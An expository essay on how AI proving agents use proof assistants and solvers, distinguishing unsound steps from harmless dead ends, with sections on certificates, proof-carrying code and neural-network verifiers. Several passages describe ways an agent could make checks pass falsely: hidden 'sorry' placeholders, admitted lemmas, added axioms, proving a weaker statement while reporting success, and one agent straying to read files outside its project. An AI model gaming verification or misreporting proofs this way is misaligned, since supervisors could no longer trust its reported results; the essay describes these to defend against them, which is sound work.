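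Even a step that preserves truth in both directions can be a bad choice. Limperg notes that what counts as provable depends on all the rules available to the search. In *ShannonProver*, Ma, Tsai and colleagues (2026) set AI agents to work in EasyCrypt, a proof assistant for cryptography. The agents tended to replace a procedure call with the procedure's own code, which leaves the program's behaviour unchanged. The command is easy to write and makes the goal look different, which the agents could mistake for progress. But any lemma about the procedure call applies only while the call is still visible. After the replacement, an agent had to prove the lemma's result from scratch or carry on with a plan that no longer worked.

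### A dead end and a false proof for the guard

Suppose an agent is trying to prove that the guard's balance never goes negative, and it decides to use the stronger invariant b ≥ 10. The step gives it three subgoals:

- the starting balance is at least 10
- if b ≥ 10 before a request, then b ≥ 10 after it
- if b ≥ 10, then b ≥ 0.

If all three were true, the balance would never go below 10, and therefore never below 0, so the step is sound. But the theorem allows any starting balance of 0 or more, which makes the opening subgoal false. Even if the company fixed that by promising to start with 1,000, the agent would still be stuck, because the guard does not preserve b ≥ 10. With a balance of 12 and a request for 5, the guard allows the payment, which leaves 12 − 5 = 7.

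A correct kernel will never accept a proof that uses this step, because the subgoal is false and so has no proof. The agent can spend a week and money on it without proving the theorem. To make progress, it has to return to b ≥ 0. Supervisors can't prevent this by forbidding agents to strengthen invariants, because many proofs require it. Lamport's proof about the message buffer, for example, did not work until he added further conditions.

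Now suppose that somebody deletes the guard's test, so that every request succeeds, and the agent covers the gap with a placeholder:

```
def pay (b x : Int) : Int := b - x

theorem step_ok (b x : Int) (h : 0 ≤ b) : 0 ≤ pay b x := by
  sorry

theorem never_negative (b : Int) (xs : List Int) (h : 0 ≤ b) :
    0 ≤ xs.foldl pay b := by
  induction xs generalizing b with
  | nil => exact h
  | cons x xs ih => exact ih (pay b x) (step_ok b x h)
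```

The theorem `never_negative` is now false. With a starting balance of 3, a single request for 5 leaves 3 − 5 = −2. The theorem's proof is still a valid induction and does not contain `sorry`, but it uses `step_ok`, which has the gap. In a long development, `step_ok` could be thousands of lines away from the theorem.

The Lean Language Reference explains that the editor still shows a double check mark beside a theorem when the `sorry` is only in something the theorem depends on. The kernel is right to accept `never_negative`, because Lean turns each `sorry` into an axiom that asserts whatever the proof is missing, and the theorem follows from that axiom. The command `#print axioms never_negative` exposes the problem by listing the axiom, `sorryAx`.

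Other proof tools also let an author omit part of a proof. *RAIN* (2026) points out that the Rocq commands `Admitted` and `Abort` end a proof attempt without producing a checker error, so a file can pass even though its main proof is missing. *TLA-Verus* (Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues, 2026) lists four ways to do this in Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. An author can `assume` a fact, `admit` the current goal, declare an `axiom`, or mark a function `external_body`, which makes Verus accept the function's promised result without checking its code. These options exist because verified code has to run on hardware and call libraries that lie outside the proof, but inside a proof they let Verus report zero errors for a program that nobody has verified.

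An unreliable step can still be true. If the guard's original test is restored and the placeholder stays, `step_ok` and the theorem are both true, but the company has no proof of the theorem. Placeholders are useful while a proof is being written. Ma and colleagues let their planning agent write `admit` for lemmas it had not yet proved, so it could check that the lemmas would fit together before spending time on each one. EasyCrypt had to accept the finished file with no `admit` left in it.

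### What a thousand steps cost

Suppose a proof has n unreliable steps and each is wrong with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is wrong is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a proof has a thousand steps and each has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. To bring that down to 1%, the error rate per step would have to fall to about one in 100,000. Larger proofs are more likely to contain an error. If each of the xv6 proof's 1.6 million lines were an unreliable step with a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error would be about 80%.

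These figures assume that errors are independent. If the thousand steps were either all right or all wrong, the chance of an error would be 0.1%, and if no proof ever contained more than one error, it would be 100%. Real errors probably cluster, since an agent that misunderstands a definition will misuse it repeatedly, so 63% is an illustration rather than a forecast. A wrong step removes the proof's support for the theorem, though the theorem may still be true.

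Nothing comparable happens with unguided steps. An agent might try a thousand dead ends, or a million, before it finds a proof, and the kernel then checks the one that worked. The failed attempts are no longer part of the argument. (There is one small exception: if the kernel has a bug, a longer search gives the agent more chances to stumble on it.)

Ma and colleagues measured how often agents take steps they later abandon before finding a valid proof. They ran Claude Opus 4.8 on 40 lemmas from cryptographic proofs. On routine lemmas about what a procedure does, the agents reached a proof almost directly. Among successful runs on lemmas that needed an invariant, 38% went back to an earlier point at least once, compared with 43% on lemmas that replace one version of a security claim with another. EasyCrypt had accepted the abandoned steps, and the backtracking does not make the final proofs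 any weaker.

The supervisor therefore has to treat the two kinds of step differently. Unreliable steps need an exhaustive search, because one is enough to invalidate the proof. Sampling doesn't help much. If one step in a thousand is bad, a reviewer who examines a hundred at random has a 10% chance of finding it. A program can do most of the exhaustive search by listing axioms and scanning for the commands that skip proofs. Unguided steps need no inspection as long as the AI's search keeps finding proofs. When that search stalls, somebody has to step in and can suggest an invariant or a better plan. Others don't have to trust that person in order to trust the proof.

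This also determines which of an agent's tools have to be reliable. *ProsaBuddy* (2026) describes agents that write Rocq proofs that real-time software meets its deadlines. The agents use search tools to find useful lemmas. These tools can return nonsense without affecting the outcome because the final audit does not use their results. The audit, however, must be correct. It runs in a separate process, checks that the lemma is unchanged, and rejects any script that leaves goals unfinished. It does not accept a proof just because the agent says it has finished or the script compiles.

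### Solver answers and compiled code

A doubtful case can be classified by what would happen if the step were wrong. The step is unreliable if the result would be an accepted theorem that may be false. If the result would be no theorem, the step can at worst waste time.

A solver may report, without giving evidence, that no integers satisfy b ≥ 0, x ≤ b and b − x < 0. If a verifier uses this answer to close the goal about the guard's paying branch, a bug in the solver could make a false goal look proved. The step is unreliable unless the supervisor has decided to put the solver in the trusted base. Many users of program verifiers make that decision, some without noticing. If the solver instead supplies a certificate that a smaller program checks, nobody has to trust the solver. The opposite answer, that suitable integers do exist, is easy to check when the solver gives them. For example,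 if the guard's test is missing, the solver might return b = 3 and x = 5, and anyone can check that 3 − 5 is negative.

A solver that times out returns no verdict, so a timeout can't add a false step to the proof. The formula may be true, false or just hard for the solver to handle. Verus users can attach hints, known as triggers, to statements that begin "for all" or "there exists". The hints control which cases the solver tries without changing what the statement means. Strelbytska and colleagues found that bad hints could send the solver into an endless loop or use up its memory. They also stopped the solver after 300 seconds, partly because a plausible but wrong proof can keep it running far longer than a correct one does. A timeout is a sign that the search needs guidance, and it would become an unreliable proof step only if a script counted "no error found in 300 seconds" as success.

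Results from compiled code are harder to classify, because the calculation may well be correct. Suppose an agent has to prove that the guard works for every balance and every request from 0 to 999. It could have Lean compile a program that tries all million combinations and reports `true`. This is much faster than having the kernel evaluate the definitions one rule at a time. But the kernel accepts the answer without repeating the calculation, so anyone relying on the proof has to trust Lean's compiler as well as the kernel.

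Using compiled code in a proof also means trusting some library code. According to the Lean Language Reference, a library can tell the compiler to run a fast replacement for a function instead of its official definition. If the two disagree, the compiled program can return `true` for a statement that is false of the official definition, and an agent can use that result to prove the false statement. A result from compiled code is therefore an unreliable step, though a careful choice of tool can make it fairly likely to be correct. The manual describes fixed, well-tested tactics that use compiled code internally as generally trustworthy, but advises much more caution about letting any author run any calculation this way.

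In *Heads up*, Breitner (2026) announced a change that makes these steps easier to find. Lean used to cover all of them with the same general axioms, so the list of axioms showed that a proof used compiled code but not where. Now each calculation gets its own named axiom, and a user can click on the name to jump to the place that introduced it. In the same discussion, Kim Morrison gave the example of `bv_decide`, a tactic that sends some problems to an external SAT solver. The solver returns a certificate that compiled Lean code checks, so the user has to trust the compiled code instead of the solver.

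### Axioms and borrowed lemmas

Adding an axiom is the most obvious unreliable step, since by definition an axiom has no proof. People sometimes need one anyway, for example to state what a processor instruction does. This is dangerous because any proof that relies on a wrong axiom looks exactly as good as one that relies on a correct axiom.

Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen's libcrux* (2026) documents a faulty definition used in the proofs of libcrux, a partly verified cryptographic library that includes a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The definition describes multiplication for certain Intel processor instructions. It takes two numbers, x and y, but computes x · x instead of x · y, apparently because of a copying error. For x = 3 and y = 2, it gives 9 instead of 6.

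The proofs also relied on unproven statements of this multiplication's correct behaviour. One was that multiplying by a power of two shifts the binary digits to the left, which would give 6, not 9. The definition and the statements therefore contradict each other, and anything can be proved from a contradiction. The solver did not detect the contradiction because an instruction in the file hid the definition from it, so it used only the statements. The error had been there for nine months. Symbolic Software counted about forty false axioms under these proofs.

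The multiplication error did not affect the deployed program, which uses the processor's own, correct multiplication, but it removed the reason to believe the proofs. So people can disagree about whether to count it as a bug. Karthikeyan Bhargavan of Cryspen, the company that makes libcrux, wrote on 12 February in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026) that nobody had so far found a bug in its verified code. He also said explicitly that users must trust the verification tools, the compilers and the system libraries. Symbolic Software added the multiplication error to its post a week later. Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, counts thirteen vulnerabilities in Cryspen's libraries. Nine were in unverified code, and four, including this one, were in the specifications and proofs. Kobeissi's count is more useful to a supervisor because an error in an axiom can hide an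 error in the code, even though this one did not.

These were human mistakes, and a competent reader could have spotted the repeated x in a single line. An agent that adds axioms freely would leave far more such lines to read. *RAIN* describes a simple defence that compares the agent's finished files with the originals and rejects any new declaration that works like an axiom. The supervisor then has to justify only the axioms that people added deliberately.

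Using a library lemma is reliable if a kernel has checked its proof, even if no living person has read that proof. Otherwise, the lemma is in effect another axiom. The library's name and how long it has been in use don't show whether its proofs have been checked. Lean's ordinary check on a new theorem depends on the imported libraries having been built honestly. The recheck that the Lean Language Reference recommends can cover the libraries too, but it also has a faster mode in which the user can choose libraries to treat as correct without rechecking them. This is sensible for libraries the supervisor has already checked, but not for one the agent has just written.

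### Informal steps approved by an AI judge

Sometimes one AI system writes an argument in ordinary mathematical prose and another AI system reads it and approves each step, without a proof assistant checking any of it. The result resembles a checked proof because every line has a verdict, but each verdict is the second system's opinion.

*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes a judge of this sort, which must elaborate each step in detail before accepting it. Its developers tested it on 21 proofs, 11 valid and 10 invalid, and acknowledge that it can still make subtle errors that a formal checker would not. The test is also too small to establish a low error rate, because even a judge that caught all 10 invalid proofs could, at the 95% confidence level, be missing about a quarter of invalid proofs in general.

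A judge that resembles the proof's author is a particular worry. *QED* (2026) describes a system for attempting open problems in mathematics that at first used the same language model to write proofs and to check them, in separate sessions. The checker often missed subtle flaws, apparently because it shared the author's habits of reasoning, and it approved too many bad proofs. Two proof checkers that share a bug have the same problem, though the bug is probably easier to fix.

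Even a decent judge is inadequate for long arguments because errors accumulate. Suppose 1% of an agent's steps are wrong and the judge misses one wrong step in ten. Then about 0.1% of the approved steps are wrong, and a thousand-step argument has roughly a 63% chance of containing an error. AI judges are still useful for deciding which approach to try. If a judge recommends a bad plan and a kernel checks the result, the plan is merely unguided. The judge's approval becomes an unreliable step only when it replaces the kernel's check.

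### Whether dead ends are really harmless

Tolerating dead ends may be risky, because an agent that can't finish a proof is under pressure to prove something else, such as the zlib theorem with Claude's added size limit. But when Ma and colleagues forced stuck agents to carry on in pilot runs, some wasted effort at the same point and others strayed from the task, for example to read files outside the project. They therefore let an agent stop after it had given up three times in a row without making progress.

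The definitions already cover the harm this objection raises, though the objection is right about the pressure. An agent that proves a weaker statement and reports success on the original has replaced G with a subgoal that does not imply G, which is an unsound step, just like checking only ten requests. Keeping a copy of the original statement where the agent cannot edit it, and comparing it with the proved statement at the end, protects against this. *RAIN* and *ProsaBuddy* both describe such a comparison. With it in place, an agent in a dead end can only fail openly or leave a trace that a checker can find.

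A system that fails openly can still leave people unsure why it failed. Strelbytska and colleagues translated system descriptions into Verus from TLA+, a language that engineers use to model databases and other distributed systems, and had Claude Opus try to prove properties of them. It proved 3,094 of one set of 5,160 translated properties. The researchers say their method's main limitation is that it can't reliably distinguish a false property from a true one that is hard to prove, so nobody knows how many of the other 2,066 are true. Some failures are also unrelated to mathematics. In a smaller experiment on 500 properties, eight remained unproved, four of them because of an error at the company that supplied the model. When the researchers ran those four again, the model proved them all at the first attempt.

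Failure to find a proof of a safety property doesn't show whether the property holds. A company that takes it to mean "probably fine" may release an unsafe system, and engineers may spend weeks repairing a working system if the company assumes it is broken. To show that the property is false, the company needs a run that ends in the bad event.

Strelbytska and colleagues describe an agent that mistook a true property for a false one. The agent was asked to prove that a protocol that keeps several computers in agreement by electing a leader never lets two computers lead in the same term. It declined and offered a ten-step run that ended with two leaders, blaming a rule that let a computer vote twice. A second agent, instructed to be sceptical, retraced the run and found that the protocol description did not allow even the first step. The first agent was sent back to work and proved the property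 in one more round.

The proof succeeded because a mistake in the description prevented any election from taking place in a group of two or more computers, so there were never two leaders. The voting rule the agent had complained about was also a mistake, and would have mattered if elections had worked. The stalled proof had led to the discovery of both defects, which a supervisor who looked only at the final result, "proved", would have missed.

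## Certificates that make an untrusted answer checkable

A certificate is evidence that a solver emits with its answer so that a supervisor can check the answer. A small checker validates the certificate without repeating the solver's search. If the solver is wrong, the check fails and the agent has only lost time. The supervisor therefore has to trust the checker instead of the solver.

### Why "unsatisfiable" needs evidence

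A solver can support the answer "satisfiable" with a model, a set of values that anyone can check in the formula. "Unsatisfiable" is a claim about every possible choice of values, so no single set of values can confirm it. Safety properties depend on this second answer because a verifier typically uses the solver to search for a way to reach the bad event, and the property holds if there isn't one.

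Solvers can report that a set of conditions has no solution when one exists. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) gives an example with three conditions on a set of integers B: it contains only numbers from 0 to 3, it contains 0, and B ∪ B has four elements. The set {0, 1, 2, 3} meets all three, but z3, a widely used SMT solver, reported that no such set exists. A verifier that had encoded a bad event as these conditions would have reported that the event could never happen.

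### A refutation in two steps

SAT solvers work on lists of clauses. A clause is a set of alternatives, at least one of which must be true. These four clauses cannot all be true together:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

With two variables, a person can try all four combinations and see that each breaks a clause. With 100 variables there would be about 10³⁰ combinations. The certificate format LRAT, which Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Efficient Certified RAT Verification*, avoids this. An LRAT certificate adds clauses that follow from earlier ones until it reaches the empty clause, which has no alternatives and so can never be true. Each new clause comes with a hint that lists the earlier clauses to use, in order. Philipp gives a certificate for the four clauses above:

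| Step | New clause | Hint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | x | 1, 2 |
| 6 | the empty clause | 5, 3, 4 |

At step 5 the checker supposes that x is false and looks up clause 1, "x or y", which can then hold only if y is true. It then looks up clause 2, "x or not y", and finds that both alternatives are false. So x must be true if clauses 1 and 2 hold, and the checker accepts "x" as clause 5.

Step 6 requires no assumptions. Clause 5 makes x true, so clause 3, "not x or y", makes y true. Clause 4, "not x or not y", is then false, so the original clauses contradict each other.

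The hints list the clauses in the order the checker needs them. An older format, DRAT, leaves out the hints, and Cruz-Filipe and colleagues note that checking one added clause may then involve finding and following up thousands of forced values. With hints, the checker looks up each listed clause once. If the clause doesn't force a value or produce the contradiction, the check fails. For example, if the hint at step 5 were 1, 3, clause 1 would still make y true, but clause 3 would already be satisfied because x is false. The checker would find no contradiction and reject the step.

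It doesn't matter who writes the hints. Cruz-Filipe and colleagues used an unverified program to work them out from the solver's DRAT proof, and a separate checker to validate the result. They built one such checker in Rocq and another in ACL2, a second proof assistant. Their theorem about the Rocq checker has the form

for every formula F and every certificate C, if check(F, C) = true, then F is unsatisfiable.

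"Every certificate" includes those from a buggy solver and those from an agent trying to cheat.

Modern solvers also add clauses that don't follow from the others. For instance, a solver may introduce a new variable z and add the clause "z". This can't make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable, because z appears nowhere else and can be set to true. A refutation is sound as long as each step preserves satisfiability in this sense. LRAT has a longer kind of hint for clauses that don't follow from the others.

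Checking used to be a bottleneck, but according to *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026), LRAT checking is now faster than solving with the SAT solver CaDiCaL. The certificates can still be huge. The largest in Philipp's tests was 4.6 gigabytes.

Even a checker this simple needs a proof that it is correct. Philipp found that lrat-check, an unverified checker, would accept the empty clause with no hints. It therefore accepted a certificate that the clauses "x or y" and "not x or y" contradict each other, although both are true whenever y is true. Philipp's verified checkers rejected the same certificate.

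### Programs that arrive with a proof

George Necula and Peter Lee applied this division of labour to whole programs in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996). They wanted to let applications install packet filters, small programs that choose which network packets an application receives. A filter runs fastest inside the operating system, but a faulty one could corrupt memory there. Their scheme, proof-carrying code, requires whoever supplies the filter to also supply a proof that it is safe.

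The operating system first publishes a safety policy. In one of their examples, a program receives a table entry made up of a tag and a data word, and the policy lets it write the data word only if the tag is not zero. When a program arrives, the operating system goes through its instructions and computes the condition under which the policy allows every memory access. For a program that tests the tag before writing, the condition is

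tag ≠ 0 → the program may write the data word,

which follows from the policy. For a program that writes without testing, the condition is simply "the program may write the data word". That doesn't follow, so the program's author cannot supply a valid proof. The operating system then checks the supplied proof against the condition it computed.

Tampering does no harm, because the condition to be proved comes from the code that arrived. If someone alters the code, the old proof will usually fail, and if it still passes, the altered code also obeys the policy. Each filter was checked only once, in 1 to 3 milliseconds, and then ran with no further checks. Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) reports that these filters were ten times faster than equivalent ones written for the interpreter of the Berkeley Packet Filter, a popular alternative.

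Necula and Lee considered the difficulty of generating proofs one of the most serious obstacles to wider use of their scheme. Their packet filters had no loops, so nobody had to find loop invariants. Proving agents have since made proofs far easier to produce, which makes the scheme much more practical. In the purchasing example, the agent that writes the guard would supply the proof, and the company would set the policy and check the proof.

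### Rebuilding an outside proof in Isabelle

Sledgehammer, a tool in Isabelle, needs much less evidence than an LRAT certificate provides. When a user asks it to prove a goal, it selects perhaps several hundred possibly relevant facts from the library and sends them to outside provers with the goal. If a prover succeeds, Sledgehammer usually keeps only the list of facts that the proof used. It passes the list to metis, a weaker prover built into Isabelle, which searches for its own proof. Isabelle's kernel checks every inference in that proof, so nobody has to trust Sledgehammer or the outside prover.

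But metis has to search again, and it may fail. In *Exploiting Instantiations from Paramodulation Proofs in Isabelle/HOL*, Bartl, Blanchette and Nipkow (2025) ran Sledgehammer on 5,000 goals. The outside provers found proofs for 3,373 of them, and Isabelle could not rebuild 164 of those proofs (about 5%). This rate overstates the problem for ordinary users, because the researchers had turned off the other built-in methods that Sledgehammer normally tries.

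More detailed evidence also helps here. For a goal about midpoints in geometry, an outside prover found four sufficient facts, but metis couldn't finish the proof from them within a second. When it was also given the points to substitute into each fact, metis finished in 50 milliseconds.

### What an SMT certificate has to justify

An SMT solver contains a SAT solver, and LRAT-style hints can certify that part of its reasoning. The rest is harder to certify.

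Some of it is theory reasoning. To the SAT solver, "x > 0" and "x < 0" are two unrelated statements. The arithmetic part of the SMT solver supplies a theory lemma, "not x > 0, or not x < 0", and the certificate has to justify it. For linear arithmetic there is a neat way to do this, which uses a result called Farkas' lemma. The goal about the purchasing guard's paying branch leads to three inequalities that should have no solution:

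−b ≤ 0
x − b ≤ 0
b − x ≤ −1

The last inequality is b − x < 0, rewritten for integers. The certificate is a list of multipliers, here 0, 1 and 1. Multiplying each inequality by its multiplier and adding the results gives 0 ≤ −1, which is false. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) sets out the three conditions the checker tests: no multiplier is negative, the variables cancel, and the number left on the right is below zero. The checker only has to multiply and add, even if the solver took a long time to find the multipliers.

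Solvers also rewrite a problem before they start on it, and a certificate must connect the rewritten problem to the original. For example, if an assumption states that some request overdraws the account, the solver may call this request r and reason about r. This is valid only if r is a new name, because a request already called r might have other properties. A statement about all requests has infinitely many instances, and the solver uses only some of them. Unless the certificate lists the instances used, the checker has to search for them.

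Even a correct proof may fail to transfer between systems. SMT solvers assume that every type has at least one member, but a type in Lean may be empty. A solver can therefore infer "something of this type is red" from "everything of this type is red", an inference that fails in Lean if the type is empty. In *Lean-SMT* (Mohamed, Mascarenhas and colleagues, 2025), the translation back into Lean fails unless Lean can show that the type has a member.

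Lean-SMT converts proofs from the SMT solver cvc5 into Lean proofs, which Lean's kernel then checks. The cvc5 format has more than 662 rules, and Lean-SMT covers about 200, chosen to suit the most common goals. It leaves any step it can't convert for the user to prove by hand. A newer tool, *crush* (2026), first tries to replay the solver's proof step by step. Replay alone proved 241 conditions from its program-verification tests. With Lean's own automation as a fallback, guided by the premises the solver had used, *crush* proved 693, compared with 431 for Lean-SMT. The fallback was often needed because cvc5 could not produce certificates in the required format for arrays, which are common in programs.

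Each of these failures can make a checker reject a true answer. A supervisor can safely accept such rejections as long as nobody treats them as evidence of a bug in the program. Checkers can also cover every answer when the task is narrow enough. For example, Philipp's AI-built checkers certified all 3,726 solver answers that a set of Verus proofs relied on.

*Hint-Based SMT Proof Reconstruction* (Clune, Barbosa and Avigad, 2026) gives another reason to keep solvers out of finished proofs. Merely renaming variables can make a solver fail on a problem it used to solve. The paper's tool takes intermediate facts from cvc5 and writes a Lean proof that doesn't call the solver, so later changes to the solver cannot break it.

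### Barrier and Lyapunov functions from neural networks

For a physical system such as a drone, the state consists of real numbers like position and speed, and a suitable invariant may be hard to write down. A barrier function expresses one as a single formula. It assigns a number B(s) to each state s so that

- B(s) ≤ 0 for every starting state
- B(s) > 0 for every unsafe state
- if B(s) ≤ 0 and the system can move from s to s′, then B(s′) ≤ 0.

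The system starts where B is at most 0 and can never leave that region, so it never reaches an unsafe state. For the guard, B can be −b, where b is the balance.

A Lyapunov function V shows that a system settles at a target. V is zero at the target, and everywhere else it is positive and falls with every step. If a controller halves the distance x to the target at each step, V(x) = x² works, because x²/4 < x² unless x is already 0. V also proves the safety property that if V starts at 10 or below, it never rises above 10. Settling itself isn't a safety property, since no finite run can refute it.

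Engineers usually build Lyapunov functions by hand from the physics of the system, often as a kind of energy, as *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) explains. Researchers now also train neural networks to propose them. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) describes a common procedure in which a solver looks for a state where the proposed function breaks one of the conditions, and training continues with that state as a counterexample. In *LLM2Cert* (2026), language models propose the functions, and an SMT solver or Lean verifies them.

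A bad proposal only wastes time. However, the last round ends when the solver reports that no violating state exists, which is another "unsatisfiable" answer, so the supervisor needs a certificate from the solver or has to trust it. Determining whether a violating state exists is also difficult, because the proposed function is itself a neural network. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* notes that SMT solvers scale poorly to deep networks because the work can grow exponentially.

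### Neural-network verifiers that emit proofs

Many networks are built from units called ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Take a tiny network that computes y = ReLU(x) − x, and suppose the claim is that y is never negative. A verifier looks for an x that makes y negative and splits the problem in two:

- If x ≥ 0, then ReLU(x) = x, so y = 0, which contradicts y < 0.
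- If x ≤ 0, then ReLU(x) = 0, so x + y = 0. But adding x ≤ 0 and y < 0 gives x + y < 0.

The proof is a tree with two leaves, and each leaf has a list of multipliers like the one for the guard. The checker confirms that the cases cover every possibility and does the arithmetic at each leaf. With 300 ReLUs there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases. Verifiers avoid most of them by computing tighter limits on the units' values, but each new limit needs its own justification in the proof. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) warns that proofs may still grow exponentially with the number of units.

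*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) shrinks proofs by deleting limits that the rest of the proof doesn't need. The work used Marabou, a verifier that can produce proofs. One set of tests used 12 networks trained as safety certificates for control systems, with 65 to 198 ReLUs each. Marabou found violations in six, verified five and ran out of memory on the last. The average proof shrank from about 164,000 lists of multipliers to 51,000, and the average checking time fell from 13.8 to 2.6 seconds. Finding an answer took about 90 seconds on average.

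Another test used 45 larger networks, with 300 ReLUs each, that advise drones on avoiding collisions. The average proof fell from 302,000 lists to 53,000, and the average checking time from 66 seconds to 8. Memory was a more serious problem than time. Without the deletions, 57 of 180 problems exceeded the 16 gigabytes available. With the simplest version of the method, none did, although 29 hit the five-hour time limit.

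A certificate can take longer to check than the answer took to find. On a network that recognises handwritten digits, Marabou's original proofs took 1,633 seconds to check on average and 1,278 seconds to produce. Deleting unneeded parts of the proofs cut checking time to 266 seconds.

Isac and colleagues want proofs partly because verifiers use rounded arithmetic, and an attacker might exploit the rounding errors. But they measured checking times with Marabou's own checker, and a supervisor who doubts Marabou would want a separate one, ideally with a correctness proof like those for LRAT checkers. The proofs about the network cover only its arithmetic, which is one part of a flying drone.

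### Valid certificates for the wrong formula

A valid certificate can refute a different formula from the one the user posed. In the standard SMT input language, a user can add an assumption temporarily and remove it later. Philipp gave Sundance, a new SMT solver for verifying programs, an input that assumes x = 1, removes that assumption, and then assumes x = 2. The remaining problem is satisfiable, with x equal to 2. Sundance ignored the removal, reported "unsatisfiable" and emitted a proof that x cannot be both 1 and 2. Philipp's verified LRAT checker correctly accepted the proof, because it does refute the formula that Sundance had constructed.

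A checker can make a similar mistake when it reads its input. Philipp wrote a formula requiring variable 8 to be true and variable 10 to be false, with the 10 written as 010. Because of the leading zero, the checker drat-trim read 010 as a base-eight number, which equals 8. It therefore processed the formula as requiring variable 8 to be both true and false, and accepted the refutation.

Philipp proposes that the checker read the original input with its own trusted parser and accept a certificate only if it refutes that input. Proof-carrying code follows the same principle, because the operating system computes the condition to be proved from the code it is about to run instead of letting the supplier state it.

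The same kind of mistake can occur earlier, when a verifier turns a program into a formula. Suppose the guard's code mistakenly pays whenever x ≤ b + 1, but the translator writes the condition as x ≤ b. The solver's certificate for the paying branch is valid, and a verified checker with its own parser accepts it, but the guard still pays a request for 4 when the balance is 3.

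## Which proof choices people make and which automation makes

A kernel or certificate checker can confirm that an argument holds, but a person or an automated system has to choose what to prove and how to prove it. Proving agents now make most of the detailed choices without help. A person's advice can still greatly shorten a search at a few points, and no search can establish whether people chose the right thing to prove.

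### The levels of choice in a proof project

For the purchasing guard, the choices range from the requirement itself down to the symbols in a single step:

| Level | Choice for the guard | When a bad choice comes to light |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What to prove | The balance never goes negative | Perhaps never, because the proof succeeds |
| Model and abstractions | Balances are integers of any size, and the guard handles one request at a time | When a theorem about the model turns out to be false, or when the real system misbehaves |
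| Invariants and lemmas | b ≥ 0 holds after every request | After the search has failed on the subgoals |
| Tactics (instructions that transform the current goal) | Use induction on the list of requests | Usually within a few steps |
| Terms (the exact values and facts that a step uses) | Apply the subtraction lemma to b, x and h | At once |

In practice, people move up and down between these levels. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* (2025), from the formal methods company Galois, describes an attempt to prove that a function was associative, meaning that grouping its inputs differently never changes the result. The theorem turned out to be false because of a data type the author had chosen earlier, so the author had to replace the type and rewrite several definitions and proofs. Most of the author's worst moments with Lean were like this, and few concerned the proof of a single theorem.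 AI models built only to prove individual theorems had therefore been little help.

### How an automated search works

Bayazıt, Li and Si (2025), in *A Case Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs in Verification*, explain Rocq with a proof that n + 0 = n for every natural number n. The claim is less trivial than it looks, because Rocq computes a sum by working through the first number, and here that number is unknown. An automated search for the proof might go like this:

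1. The model proposes `reflexivity`, a tactic that proves an equation if both sides compute to the same thing. Rocq can't compute n + 0, so it returns an error.
2. The model proposes splitting the goal into two cases, n = 0 and n = m + 1. Rocq accepts this. In the zero case the goal is 0 + 0 = 0, which `reflexivity` proves. In the other case the goal simplifies to (m + 0) + 1 = m + 1. To prove that, the model needs m + 0 = m, which is the original claim with a different letter.
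3. The search returns to the original goal, and the model proposes `induction`. The two cases are the same as before, but Rocq now supplies the assumption m + 0 = m. The model uses it to rewrite the left side as m + 1, and `reflexivity` finishes the proof.

Returning to an earlier goal is called backtracking. Rocq accepted the case split because it was a sound step, but it did not lead to a proof. The error in step 1 used up one attempt, whereas the dead end in step 2 became apparent only after more work.

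Many current systems write a whole proof at once and then repair it. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple version of this loop for vericoding, in which an AI writes both a program and its proof from a formal specification. The model fills the gaps in a file, a script looks for known ways of cheating, and the verifier checks the result. If either check fails, the error messages go into the next prompt. The loop stops after five failures, or ten on the hardest problems.

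The failed attempt with the fewest errors is not always the best one to repair. Yang, Neamtu and colleagues (2025) point out in *VeruSAGE* that splitting one difficult property into several easier ones increases the number of errors but is often the right thing to do. Their system therefore accepts extra errors after a split, provided that the original error has gone and no new ones appear outside the split.

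Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, built a more elaborate system, EasyProver, around Anthropic's Fable 5 model. An agent can start other agents, each with its own copy of the project, to work on a lemma or try a different approach. These agents return a proof, a counterexample or partial findings, and the parent agent decides what to pursue next. The parent doesn't see the failed attempts, so they don't take up its limited working memory. In one example, a tool tried many tactics on a goal at once, producing about 30,000 tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one), but returned only the tactic that worked, which was about 30 tokens long. The hardest proofs used more than 300 agents.

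In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, Yao (2026) compared a single agent that keeps working on a problem with a coordinator that sends out several agents. The coordinator solved more of the moderately difficult problems and used fewer tokens, but the single agent did better on the hardest ones, where uninterrupted work seems to help.

### What one good choice is worth

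Suppose a proof depends on five successive choices, each with ten options, and only one combination works. A blind search may have to try

10 × 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 100,000

paths. If a person settles two of the choices correctly, only three remain, and the search has at most 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 paths to try. More generally, if each choice has b options, settling k choices divides the number of paths by bᵏ. If the person gets either choice wrong, none of the remaining 1,000 paths works, although the mistake still can't make a false theorem look true.

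This growth limited the early theorem provers. Averill (2026) recounts in *Consult the Scholar* that the Logic Theorist, a 1956 program, proved 38 of 52 theorems from Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. Researchers hoped that computers would soon prove new theorems unaided, but by the 1970s they had found that substantial proofs needed human guidance. Proof assistants grew out of a compromise in which people supplied the strategy and the key lemmas, and the machine did the tedious parts and checked the result.

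Language models narrow the search by ranking the options at each choice. If the right option is always among a model's top two, five choices give only 2⁵ = 32 paths, and a person who settles two of those choices reduces the number to 8. That advice saves up to 24 attempts, compared with up to 99,000 in a blind search. Most advice therefore becomes less valuable as models improve, even if the advice itself is just as good.

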